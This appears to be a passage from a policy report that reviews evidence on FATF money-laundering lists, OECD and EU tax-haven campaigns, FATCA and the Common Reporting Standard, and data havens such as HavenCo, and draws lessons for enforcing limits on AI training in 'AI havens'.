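The reversal is striking because the FATF chose countries with weak systems, which one might expect to be slow to reform. But listing comes with an action plan, and if the plan includes the law, the country cannot expect to leave the list without passing it. Morse's comparison is good evidence that listing and the plan together change laws, but it does not separate the effect of the fear of losing money from the effects of the deadlines, the embarrassment or the advice.

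Peer review without listing seems to have had less effect on laws than listing did. Morse points out that Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, were much slower to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries. Both were FATF members and went through its evaluations.

The 2000 list also changed laws quickly. Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, reviews how the first 15 listed countries and territories responded. The four biggest offshore centres (the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama) soon met all the FATF's demands. Seven others made major concessions, and three did enough to avoid sanctions. Only Nauru moved too slowly, and the United States and other FATF members imposed full economic sanctions on it.

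FATF members sometimes negotiated the wording of these laws directly. Nershi retells political scientist Daniel Drezner's account of a meeting at the US Treasury, where officials from the United States and several allies went through a listed country's new law line by line. They marked unclear passages and possible loopholes, and the country's representative promised amendments. In 2001 the FATF rejected Philippine laws before the president signed them, and the president sent them back to congress. One senator complained, "I thought the Philippines is a Republic, not a commonwealth."

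### Why banks might punish a listed country

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) attributes the new laws to market enforcement, in which banks and investors move their money out of a country after the FATF lists it.

Governments require banks to identify their customers and check the riskier ones more closely, and they punish banks that fail to. Morse puts the fines for such failures at close to $2 billion in 2021, and mentions a $1.1 billion fine on Standard Chartered for money laundering and sanctions breaches. One of the easiest ways for a bank to judge a customer's risk is to look at the country they come from, and the FATF's list gives it a simple, credible measure of how risky that country is.

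Customers in a listed country then face more questions, slower payments and higher charges. Some foreign banks may stop doing business in a small country because it is not worth the trouble. This hurts the country's own banks, so they press their government to meet the FATF's standards, although banks do not usually ask for stricter regulation. Morse finds that countries that depend most on cross-border banking reform fastest, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

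The Philippines is one of her main cases. Lending by foreign banks to Philippine banks changed little when the FATF first put the country on its grey list, but it fell sharply later, particularly when the FATF threatened to move the country to a harsher category. Sending money to the Philippines also became much more expensive. The country relies on money that Filipinos abroad send home, and the companies that handle these transfers became important supporters of reform.

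In Thailand, too, business groups and officials pushed for reform because they feared the list. They may have been motivated by embarrassment as well as money. A commentary from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Thailand had joined a group that included North Korea, Iran and Syria.

These cases make the explanation plausible, but lending to a single country can fall for many reasons. Lending to Turkey also declined while it was on the list, but the FATF was also threatening to suspend Turkey's membership at the time. Researchers have to compare many countries to find out whether listing itself drives money away.

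### Does listing cost a country money?

Morse did this with quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on what banks owe and lend across borders. In 2024 two other political scientists, Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance, published a challenge to her result.

Case-Ruchala and Nance began by reproducing the result in Morse's 2019 article. The model estimates how listing changes the logarithm of a country's cross-border bank liabilities, controlling for lasting differences between countries, a trend over time, and economic conditions such as inflation and debt. The coefficient on listing was −0.157, which means liabilities fell by about 14 percent. That is a large effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance calculate that the median country's liabilities fell by 10 percent during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

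The estimate came from 656 observations, each covering one country in one quarter. Only ten of the countries had been on the list. The full data covered 47 listed countries, but 37 dropped out because the model discards any observation missing a figure for inflation, debt or another control.

Case-Ruchala and Nance therefore ran the model without the controls. On the same 656 observations, the coefficient was −0.148, so the controls had made little difference in that sample. Without the controls, they could use 2,680 observations, including all 47 listed countries. In this larger sample, the coefficient shrank to −0.029, which corresponds to a fall of about 3 percent in the outcome, and was no longer statistically significant. When they kept the controls and used statistical estimates for the missing figures, the coefficient was +0.047, also not significant.

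Case-Ruchala and Nance raised a second problem, which is that the FATF lists countries at different times. Suppose it lists country A in 2010 and country B in 2013. The usual method measures the effect on B partly by comparing it with A, even though A's lending may still be changing because of its own listing. To avoid this, they compared each group of newly listed countries with countries the FATF never listed, then averaged the results. They also extended the data to cover 2000 to 2020. They found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment (shares, bonds and similar assets), foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

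This last set of results is weaker than it may seem. The average effect on quarterly bank liabilities was −0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.43 to +0.23. If these figures are logarithms, as in the earlier models, the interval runs from a fall of 35 percent to a rise of 26 percent, which includes Morse's 14 percent. The simpler estimate of −0.029 is more precise and would rule out an average fall of more than about 6 percent, but it comes from the method that Case-Ruchala and Nance criticise. They are cautious because few countries joined the list in any one period, and they accept that some countries may suffer even if the average one does not. They have shown that the best-known evidence of general harm depends on a small sample.

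Morse (2024) does not seem to have published a reply, though her curriculum vitae lists a paper with Case-Ruchala and Nance, "Signal, Noise, or Something in Between", about how listing affects banks' decisions.

### Why the estimates differ

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold reached a very different answer in a 2021 IMF working paper. They used machine learning to choose which economic conditions to control for, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. For an economy the size of Trinidad and Tobago's, that would be about $2 billion a year. The imaginary licence fee for prohibited AI training in the earlier example would bring its government $240 million. Lost capital inflows are not the same as lost income, but a government that might keep the data centre if it believed Case-Ruchala and Nance would have a strong reason to turn it away if it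 believed Kida and Paetzold.

Researchers have also studied messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Matthew Collin and colleagues reported in 2016 that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad. A later analysis of SWIFT data by Collin and others, which Nershi cites, found no evidence that financial flows to grey-listed countries had fallen.

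Nershi studied the older list of 2000 and 2001 and asked what it did to whole economies. For each listed country, the dissertation builds a "synthetic" twin from a weighted average of unlisted countries. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, and a computer chooses them so that the twin resembles the real country before listing. The estimated effect in each later year is then:

effect = actual GDP per person − weighted average of GDP per person in the unlisted countries

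Suppose a twin made of 60 percent country X and 40 percent country Y matches the listed country through the 1990s. If GDP per person is later $10,000 in X and $15,000 in Y, the twin's is $12,000. A listed country with $11,000 is $1,000 below its twin.

Nine of the 23 listed countries and territories had enough data for the comparison and no obvious economic upheaval that would distort it. After listing, GDP per person averaged 19 percent below the twin's in the Bahamas, 10 percent below in Dominica and 4 percent below in Israel. Egypt, Guatemala, Hungary, Nigeria, Panama, and St. Vincent and the Grenadines showed little difference.

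These losses are hard to attribute entirely to the FATF. The Bahamas was on the list for about a year but stayed below its twin for the next fourteen years. The FATF listed Israel in June 2000, shortly before the second Palestinian uprising began and during a worldwide collapse in technology shares. Either event could explain a 4 percent shortfall. Nershi excluded Lebanon because of its 2006 war but included Israel.

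Nershi suggests that countries with large service industries lost more after being listed, because foreign investors can pull out of a bank more easily than a farm. The Bahamas, where services made up 71 percent of the economy before listing, fits this pattern. But services made up about 60 percent in both Dominica and St. Vincent, and only Dominica fell behind. Nershi offers the idea as a working hypothesis, and a sample of nine countries can't support much more.

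| Study | List | What it measured | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | From 2010 | Cross-border bank liabilities, ten listed countries | 14 percent lower |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | From 2010 | The same, 47 listed countries | 3 percent lower, not significant |
| Kida and Paetzold | Grey list | Capital inflows | Lower by 7.6 percent of GDP |
| Collin and colleagues, 2016 | Grey list | Number of payments received | Up to 10 percent lower |
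| Nershi | 2000 and 2001 | GDP per person, nine countries | 4 to 19 percent lower in three, little change in six |

Some of these results could be compatible because they measure different things. Bank liabilities are the total amount outstanding, so they may barely change in a year when new investment falls sharply. The number of payments can fall while their total value holds steady if banks turn away families sending $200 but keep companies sending $2 million. The results also depend on which countries a study includes, as the ten in Morse's sample show.

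Studies that compare the months before and after a listing may also miss earlier losses. Countries often join the grey list more than a year after their evaluations, and investors who read an evaluation may leave long before the listing. Case-Ruchala and Nance found no significant change in bank liabilities in the years before listing either, though this estimate also has wide margins of error.

The older list was also harsher than the grey list. In 2000, FATF members agreed at least to issue advisories requiring their banks to make extra checks on every transaction with a listed country, and they threatened to go further. Nershi therefore regards the older list as economic coercion by powerful states, and thinks the grey list did less damage because it carried no comparable threat. If so, the losses in the Bahamas are evidence of what government restrictions do, but little evidence of what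 banks do when a government leaves the choice to them.

### The "rational myth"

Governments work hard to leave the grey list, even though it may do little financial harm on average. Case-Ruchala and Nance explain this with the idea of a "rational myth". The term comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt procedures because they look rational and proper, without checking whether they work.

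Officials see the FATF's trained assessors, scored ratings and assessment handbook of nearly 200 pages, and assume that a listing must have serious consequences. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of the blacklist concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". Governments then pass laws to avoid those consequences, and other governments take the laws as proof that the list is powerful. On this account, the list can change laws for years even if it has no effect on financial flows.

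The belief is also useful to people who want reform for other reasons. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and civil society groups used the threat of economic harm to press governments to comply, and how governments used it to weaken opposition to stricter laws.

Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed people in the industry to find out why banks might ignore the lists. Interviewees said that the FATF's lists are only a few among many. A compliance officer quoted in earlier research worked with about 420 lists, whose titles alone filled 35 pages. Banks can also buy detailed information on individual customers from specialist companies, which is more useful than knowing which country a customer comes from. Thirteen large banks developed a standard questionnaire for checking other banks. Nine of its 107 questions refer to the FATF, but none refers to its lists.

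This evidence has limits. There were only seven interviews, and several were with companies that sell customer data, which have a commercial reason to consider country lists crude. A bank can also give the FATF's list little weight in its own risk formula and still have to follow it. A bank in Paris, for example, must obey the EU's high-risk list, which draws on the FATF's.

A government may also be right to fear listing even if the average country loses nothing. Morse notes that Vanuatu and Nauru both went through periods when no bank would do business there. Such cases are very rare, and one or two would barely change an average across 47 countries, but a finance minister who has heard of them might reasonably pass a law as insurance. The "myth" may therefore partly be a sensible response to a small risk of a very large loss.

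### Laws on paper

Nearly all governments now have these laws, whatever their reasons for passing them. Nershi reports that 96 percent of states were compliant or largely compliant with the FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Far fewer governments get good results. In a 2022 review of 120 countries and territories, the FATF found that 52 percent had adequate laws and structures for establishing who really owns and controls companies, but only 9 percent were effective at it.

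Some governments have set up the required institutions, but these are little used. Niger created and staffed a financial intelligence unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Eighteen months later, according to Nershi, it had received no reports. Many developing countries have never tried a money-laundering case.

Rich countries do not necessarily do better. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this by posing as customers and emailing thousands of firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose real owner would stay hidden. Under international standards, such firms should establish who their customer is. Some emails gave the firm extra reason for suspicion, and the researchers varied the wording at random to see what difference it made.

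Nershi reports that firms in the United States followed the rules in only 30 percent of cases and firms in the United Kingdom in 52 percent. Mentioning the FATF by name had no significant effect on whether firms replied or complied. The best-known of these experiments tested company-formation firms, which generally face lighter supervision than banks, though later writers cite the experiments as evidence about banks. The experiments are good evidence that a rule can exist in a country's law and go unenforced, but only indirect evidence about how banks handle payments from listed countries.

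Nershi found a similar gap in newer rules on cryptocurrency. Using records from exchanges, where customers trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, Nershi looked for trades that clustered suspiciously around certain amounts. For example, a customer who wants to avoid an identity check at $1,000 might trade $990. Countries differed in how strictly they enforced the same kind of law, and Nershi concludes that current evaluations do not measure enforcement well.

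Nobody can say with much confidence whether listing reduces crime. There are no good figures on how much money criminals launder, so researchers cannot tell whether the amount has fallen. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse says that countries that adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing later have fewer attacks and deaths, but describes this as a correlation. A government worried enough about terrorism to pass the law has probably also hired more police, which could explain the drop.

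Morse's main findings come from the first half of the 2010s and concern a change in the law, which a parliament can make quickly. The FATF has since put more weight on the results that laws produce, and these take longer to achieve, as they did in Monaco. The finding that almost every listed country complied within five years may therefore not hold for these harder demands.

### What would carry over to an AI haven

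A government that stopped prohibited AI training would lose whatever premium its customers were paying, whereas making terrorist financing a crime does not close down an industry. The coalition should therefore expect more resistance than the FATF met. It could also expect some havens to copy a training limit into their law but leave the data centre running. If the list were badly designed, such a law might get a state removed from it without taking any chips out of use.

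Market enforcement works only if companies are afraid to deal with the listed state. Banks are afraid because their own regulators can fine them. A firm that sells cooling equipment or leases network cables to an AI haven has no such fear unless coalition governments pass laws that penalise it.

A listing that works through banks also affects people who have nothing to do with the offence. Philippine remittance companies lobbied for reform because the list was costing them business. A data centre has few suppliers and customers, and most may be abroad, so few local businesses may have a reason to lobby. In Malaysia, companies that run lawful data centres might press the government to shut a prohibited one if they thought Microsoft or Google would otherwise leave. A country whose only large data centre is the prohibited one would have nobody in the industry to press for its closure.

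Listing could even help the haven find customers. Some earlier studies of the FATF's lists found that money flowed into certain countries after listing, perhaps because people learned from the list where the rules were lax. Case-Ruchala and Nance regard this "advertising effect" as an open question for banking. The danger is more obvious with AI, because a developer that every coalition member has turned away is looking for the information the list would contain.

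Finally, the FATF's lists may get much of their power from governments' belief that being listed has consequences. Governments had seen FATF members impose sanctions on Nauru years before the grey list existed. A new AI coalition would have no such record, so the first haven it listed would probably wait to see whether any supplier actually left.

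## What did pressure on tax havens achieve?

Tax havens had more to lose from reform than most countries on the FATF's lists. A tax haven lets foreigners hold money or book profits at little or no tax, and until about ten years ago many havens also hid the owners' names from tax authorities in their home countries. Customers paid for that secrecy, so a government that gave it up could expect to lose business. Barred developers would similarly pay an AI haven for permission to train.

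Secrecy mattered because tax offices depend on banks for information. If a French resident put money in a French bank, the bank reported the interest to the French tax office. If the same person used a Swiss bank, the tax office usually learned of the interest only when the customer declared it.

### The OECD's first list

The OECD's *Harmful Tax Competition* report of 1998 argued that tax regimes designed to attract mobile capital erode other countries' tax bases and shift the burden onto labour and consumption. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members with strict bank secrecy, abstained from approving it. In June 2000 the OECD named 35 tax havens and threatened them with "defensive measures" unless they promised within about a year to share information with foreign tax authorities and end low rates that only foreigners could use.

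Most of the 35 were small states and territories, many in the Caribbean and the Pacific. They objected that the OECD had given them no say in the rules and was asking more of them than of Switzerland and Luxembourg. Some promised to reform only if every OECD member did the same. In May 2001 the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew American support for much of the project, saying the United States would not help dictate other countries' tax rates. The OECD then dropped its demand about special low rates, asked only for transparency and exchange of information, and agreed not to punish havens before it punished its own members for the same failings. In 2003 it conceded that a "level playing field" did not yet exist.

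Jason Sharman, in *Havens in a Storm* (2006), attributes much of this retreat to the arguments made against the campaign. The OECD's influence rests on its reputation as an impartial expert, so the charge of hypocrisy hurt it more than it would have hurt a government. The loss of American support may instead explain the retreat, but the two causes are hard to separate because the campaign's opponents also used these arguments to lobby Washington.

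The FATF published its own first list the same month, and the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and Panama were on both. All three soon met the FATF's demands on money laundering, but Liechtenstein resisted the OECD until 2009. The US Treasury backed the FATF, which also asked for less, since a haven could pass a law against money laundering and keep most of its customers.

### Twelve treaties to leave the list

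The financial crisis left rich countries short of tax revenue and revived the campaign. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened havens with economic sanctions, and the OECD listed 42 that did not meet its standard. To comply, each had to sign at least 12 treaties promising to exchange tax information. All of them agreed within five days, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

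*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tested that claim. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of 2009, but nearly a third of that year's treaties were with other havens, which did nothing to help France or Germany collect tax. The threshold of 12 treaties per haven was also very low. By the paper's count, there were 52 havens and about 220 possible partners, so a full network would have needed around 11,000 treaties. Meeting the threshold required at most 624, less than 6 percent of that total.

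The treaties were weak because they provided for information only on request. To get information from Switzerland, the French tax office had to name a taxpayer and show grounds for suspicion, which required already knowing most of the answer. It could not ask for a list of French account holders. The United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank alone had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

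To find out whether the treaties moved money anyway, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositor's country, for each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They could see, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland before and after the two countries amended their treaty in August 2009. They estimated:

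log(deposits of country *i* in haven *j* in quarter *q*) = α + β × signed + γ + θ + error

"Signed" is 1 if country *i* and haven *j* have a treaty in that quarter and 0 otherwise. The term γ controls for lasting differences between pairs of countries, such as distance or a common language, and θ controls for events that affect every pair in the same quarter, such as the financial crisis. β then measures how deposits changed after a treaty compared with pairs that had none. The estimate of β was −0.116, which means deposits fell by about 11 percent relative to those pairs.

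Many of these deposits belonged to companies with no reason to fear the treaties. If tax evaders owned half of the deposits, as the economists assume, the evaders' share fell by about 22 percent. Most evaders therefore seem to have left their money where it was.

The money that did move went mainly to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that had one. Between 2007 and 2011, foreign deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed only two satisfactory treaties, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

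After the French-Swiss amendment, for example, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people was secretly taped suggesting moving two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The family brought the money home only after the press published the tapes.

To check whether something else could have hurt the havens that signed, Johannesen and Zucman looked at deposits that banks place with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion. Treaties had no effect on these deposits, which supports the result. But the shift between havens is less certain than the 11 percent fall, because the economists could no longer detect the shift when they also allowed for everything that happened to each country and each haven in a given year. Nearly a quarter of haven deposits were in the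 names of companies in other havens, often shell companies that hid the real owner. These deposits seem to have reacted much more strongly, though the economists cannot trace the owners.

The treaties did not lead many people to declare their foreign income either. French residents declared only about 10 percent of the interest they earned in Switzerland in 2011. Across the EU, the declared share rose no faster for countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than for those that had not.

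### A penalty on banks

In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to find their American customers and report their accounts. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it income from American sources must withhold 30 percent of the payment. A bank that refused and was due $10 million in dividends on American shares would receive $7 million, even if hardly any of its clients were American.

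FATCA needed no list of havens because its penalty applied to banks in any country. A customer could not escape the act by moving to a second haven if banks there also held American shares, as nearly every large bank does. Secrecy laws at home forbade many banks to report, so they needed their own governments to lift the ban. According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), American agreements under the act covered 113 countries by 2022.

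A penalty of this kind works only if the country imposing it controls something everyone needs, in this case access to American financial markets. This one also primarily served the United States. Only some of the agreements provide for American banks to send information in return.

### A common rule for banks

In 2013 the G20 and the OECD endorsed the Common Reporting Standard, a system modelled on FATCA. Banks in each participating country identify their foreign customers and report their balances, interest and dividends to the local tax office, which passes the information to the customers' home countries every year. The home country no longer has to suspect a particular taxpayer before it can get this information. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and Parrinello counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*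 (2026) puts the number of accounts these administrations report at 111 million a year.

Participating havens included Switzerland, Luxembourg, Singapore and Hong Kong. Their participation partly answered the complaint that small states had made in 2000. It also gave havens less reason to hold out, because a haven that started reporting now had fewer non-reporting rivals to lose customers to.

The result looks much better than that of the 2009 treaties, although the money stayed offshore. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates offshore wealth from gaps in the world's investment statistics. When a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank, the United States records a liability to foreigners, but neither France nor Switzerland records the matching asset. By adding up these gaps and an estimate for bank deposits, the paper finds that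 households held about $13 trillion offshore in 2023. This was roughly 10 percent of world GDP, about the same share as in the previous two decades.

The share of offshore wealth hidden from tax authorities fell. Faye and colleagues cite estimates that owners failed to report 90 to 95 percent of offshore wealth in 2007 and 2008. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion shrank by a factor of about three over ten years. According to The Wire, the report also found that about 25 percent of offshore wealth remains untaxed. For $13 trillion of offshore wealth, a drop from 90 percent to 25 percent would cut the hidden amount from $11.7 trillion to about $3.3 trillion.

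These global figures rely heavily on data from Denmark, where researchers could compare foreign banks' reports with people's tax records. They found that only 17 percent of Danes' foreign financial wealth was still hidden. Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well, because the information they receive is often worse and their tax offices may be less able to use it. Preliminary work at the EU Tax Observatory also suggests that banks report about 40 percent less wealth in tax havens than is actually there.

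Part of that gap comes from havens that joined the system but enforce it weakly. Parrinello cites research by Annette Alstadsæter and colleagues, who found that strong enforcement by a haven increased the money its customers brought home by up to 73 percent, while customers did not react to weak enforcement.

Another part comes from how the standard assigns the duty to report. Bomare and Collin's *When Bankers Become Informants* uses leaked records from an Isle of Man bank to show that the rules excused it from reporting 81 percent of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there. The duty fell on investment funds, trust companies and similar firms, some of which the account holders controlled. Other customers bought assets that the standard does not cover. About 9 percent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property.

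### Peer review and the European Union's list

The OECD-hosted Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes runs the tax equivalent of the FATF's mutual evaluations. It had 161 members in 2020, according to Scoop's *International Community Continues Making Progress Against Offshore Tax Evasion*. Its reviewers check whether a country's laws let its tax office obtain information about bank accounts and company owners, and whether the country shares that information when another country asks.

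By November 2011, the Forum's reviewers had approved 68 percent of the treaties in Johannesen and Zucman's data and rejected 13 percent. A treaty could pass review and still catch few evaders, because the reviewers tested whether countries followed the request system, not whether it worked. The OECD later credited voluntary disclosure schemes and offshore investigations with identifying about €102 billion in extra revenue over the Forum's first ten years, but that total does not show how much the reviews produced.

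A poor Global Forum review can now also put a country on the EU's list of "non-cooperative" tax jurisdictions, which began in December 2017. The EU judges countries by their tax transparency, the fairness of their tax rules and their action against companies that shift profits abroad. A country that promises reform goes on a monitoring list, Annex II, while the EU waits for results. The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* reports that the EU listed Vietnam in February 2026 after a poor Global Forum review, and later took Belize off the monitoring list after a good one.

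EU governments penalize dealings with listed jurisdictions. Luxembourg companies may lose the tax deduction for interest and royalties they pay to entities in those places, according to Dimitrova's (2026) *Official Publication Of The Newly Updated EU List Of Non-cooperative Tax Jurisdictions*. At a tax rate of 25 percent, a company that pays €1 million in interest to an entity in Vanuatu would owe €250,000 more without the deduction. A&O Shearman's *EU Tax Blacklist (October 2026)* describes German defensive measures and reporting duties. Listed countries can also lose access to EU funds, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a eliminat două țari de pe lista „paradisurilor fiscale”*.

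Eight places remained on the list after the October 2026 update. Three are American territories (Guam, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands), two are British territories (Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands), and the others are Vanuatu, Palau and Russia. All except Russia are tiny. Another ten countries and territories are on the monitoring list.

The EU's list covers only "third country jurisdictions" (European Commission, 2025), so a member state cannot appear on it however it behaves. Austria, Belgium, Cyprus and Luxembourg, all EU members, were among the 13 havens whose deposits Johannesen and Zucman studied. International Tax Review's *EU plays it safe with tax blacklist* reported that the first list, with 17 names, also drew criticism for omitting well-known havens outside the EU.

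The EU has also been patient with a larger neighbour. In February 2026 the Council of the EU complained that Türkiye was still not automatically exchanging information with one member state, presumably Cyprus, which Türkiye does not recognise. It had made such demands in ten earlier sets of conclusions since 2021. Yet in October Türkiye was still only on the monitoring list, according to Báo Gia Lai's *EU đưa Việt Nam ra khỏi danh sách* (2026).

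Little research seems to isolate the EU list's effect. When the EU removed Fiji, Samoa and Trinidad and Tobago in February 2026, it presented their reforms as evidence of the list's impact, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU updates its list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes*. But Trinidad and Tobago, which is now seeking large data centres, had been on the first list in 2017, so if the list caused its reforms, it took more than eight years to do so.

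The two countries that left the EU's blacklist in October 2026 were Vietnam, after eight months, and Panama, after more than six and a half years. Luxembourg's deduction rule normally follows the list in force on 1 January, so it never applied to Vietnam, but the Vietnamese government reformed anyway. According to Eunews' *Panama and Vietnam removed from the EU's blacklist of tax havens* (2026), Panama had to change a tax exemption for income from abroad, whereas Vietnam's problem was how it exchanged information. Panama's exemption helped to attract foreign business, which may be why Panama took so much longer to give it up. Two cases cannot prove this, but havens in the older campaign also resisted most where reform threatened their income.

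### The United States stayed outside

The United States, which did much to end secrecy elsewhere, does not take part in the Common Reporting Standard. It sends some information to countries with reciprocal FATCA agreements, but American banks do not have to identify or report the people behind accounts held by companies. A Mexican businesswoman could therefore hold an account in Miami through a company she owns without Mexico's tax office learning her name.

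Foreign money has continued to arrive. The estimates by Faye and colleagues show how the location of offshore wealth changed:

| Financial centre | Share in 2001 | Share in 2023 | In the Common Reporting Standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Almost half before the 2008 crisis | 22% | Yes |
| Hong Kong | 4% | 20% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 20% | Yes |
| Singapore | 7% | 10% | Yes |
| United States | 2% | 10% | No |

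Most of this shift cannot be an escape from reporting, since Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, which gained the most, both report. Faye and colleagues think the growth of Asian economies explains much of the rise in Asia. They also warn that the boundaries between centres are blurred, because a bank can manage money in Zurich but record it in Singapore. The American case is more suspicious, since research they cite suggests that deposits moved to the United States from havens that had joined the standard.

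Financial secrecy in the United States particularly affects Latin America. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that Latin Americans hold 44 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States. In principle, some form of automatic exchange of tax information could cover 76 percent of the region's offshore wealth. If wealth in the United States stays mostly secret, the share covered falls to 44 percent.

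Some poor countries are outside the system because a country can receive information only if it can collect similar information from its own banks and keep data secure, and many tax offices cannot. About 37 percent of the offshore wealth of sub-Saharan Africans is in accounts that no automatic exchange covers. Godar and Vergara suggest that rich countries send the poorest ones information without asking for any in return.

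The United States stayed outside the common rule, which weakens the claim that the rule ended bank secrecy. But the rule did not necessarily fail, since hidden wealth seems to have fallen by about two-thirds even though the world's largest financial centre did not take part.

### What moved the havens

Havens that were named quickly made promises, but only to do what the demand literally required. The OECD's first list produced commitments and very few treaties. The 2009 list came with a threat of sanctions and produced hundreds of treaties, because signing twelve was enough to get a haven off the list. An AI coalition could repeat this mistake by removing a host from its list once the host had signed inspection agreements with a set number of members. A developer could then rent the same chips through a company in a country with no such agreement.

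FATCA changed what banks did in over a hundred countries without persuading anyone that the rule was fair. It probably also made the common standard possible. Once banks had built systems to find their American customers, finding their French ones cost much less, and havens that had already given up secrecy for the United States had a weaker case for refusing France. This makes it hard to say how much of the fall in hidden wealth came from FATCA's penalty and how much from the common standard. The order of events suggests that the penalty got havens to cooperate and the common standard kept the money from moving elsewhere. The nearest equivalent to FATCA for AI would be a condition on the sale of chips, which would apply in whichever country hosted them.

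Bank deposits are also an imperfect analogy for data centres. A customer can send money from Zurich to Singapore in a day, but a purpose-built training site takes a year or more to replace, so AI training should move between havens more slowly unless other havens have chips ready to rent. Partial enforcement may also achieve less in AI. Tax offices collect revenue from every hidden account they discover, so an agreement that exposes two-thirds of hidden wealth is a major success even if the rest stays hidden, but an agreement that stopped two-thirds of prohibited training runs might still fail at its main purpose if one of the others produced the model it was meant to prevent.

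A large state that stayed outside would do more damage for the same reason. The United States holds about a tenth of offshore wealth, and tax authorities elsewhere have made progress without it, but it holds about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. The tax campaign also took 19 years from the OECD's first report to the first automatic exchanges, and during that time most evaders kept their money and went undetected.

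## What happened to data havens and bulletproof hosts?

A data haven is the computing equivalent of a tax haven, a place whose permissive laws let people store or publish information that is illegal elsewhere. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when governments began to pass privacy laws and some companies moved their databases to countries with looser ones. The most famous attempt to create a data haven was HavenCo, which opened in 2000 on a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea.

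### HavenCo on Sealand

Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, pieced together the history of the data haven HavenCo from its business plan, British government files and its founders' accounts. In the 1960s Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied a platform seven miles off the English coast and declared it the Principality of Sealand. A British court acquitted him of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform lay outside British waters. HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, had considered basing the company in Anguilla, but gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could close a company, whereas on Sealand they would deal only with the Bates family.

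HavenCo promised its customers servers that no foreign court could reach. It expected most of them to be companies protecting their records from subpoenas, which are court orders to hand over evidence. It refused to host spam, child pornography or the laundering of drug money. Its business plan predicted that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year, but HavenCo found about ten customers, most of them gambling sites.

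HavenCo depended on the mainland for its internet connection. The fibre-optic cable to England was late. The company had planned for a British blockade, but it was cut off for two months when the firm that provided service through the cable went bankrupt in the dot-com crash. HavenCo's satellite link carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time.

Hosting on Sealand also depended on other countries' banks. A gambling site has to take payments from its players, so it needed a company in a country where it could open an account. It usually rented servers in that country too, because hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land, by Lackey's estimate. Sealand also didn't protect customers with offices elsewhere, because a court could order their managers to produce the data and jail them if they refused.

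HavenCo's relations with its host broke down in 2002. A Malaysian entrepreneur wanted to stream films from Sealand, but the Bates family turned him down, fearing that the United States would put pressure on Sealand through Britain. That November the family agreed to take over HavenCo and restructure its debts. According to Lackey, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept computers he had left behind, which he called nationalisation. Bates's son Michael, who by then ran Sealand, disputes this account. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

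Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much, because it had no independent court to enforce its contract with its host. A barred AI developer would face the same risk with far more valuable equipment. HavenCo's shortage of customers is weaker evidence about AI, because those customers had lawful alternatives. Gambling sites could rent servers in Europe, and the Tibetan government in exile, an early customer, moved to a hosting company in Arkansas. If an AI agreement covered nearly every country with large data centres, a barred developer would have no such alternative and might accept a much worse host.

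### Why bulletproof hosts survive

Bulletproof hosts rent servers to customers and ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Britain's National Crime Agency describes bulletproof hosting as a digital "safe haven" for cybercriminals in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025). These hosts operate in ordinary countries, often under ordinary company names, and do not need a country of their own.

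Some survive because a government protects them, or ignores them as long as their victims live abroad. Foreign police can identify the building and its owner and still find nobody willing to search it. Others survive because they can move cheaply. They mostly need standard servers, an internet connection and copies of their customers' files, all of which they can get in many countries.

### Disconnecting McColo

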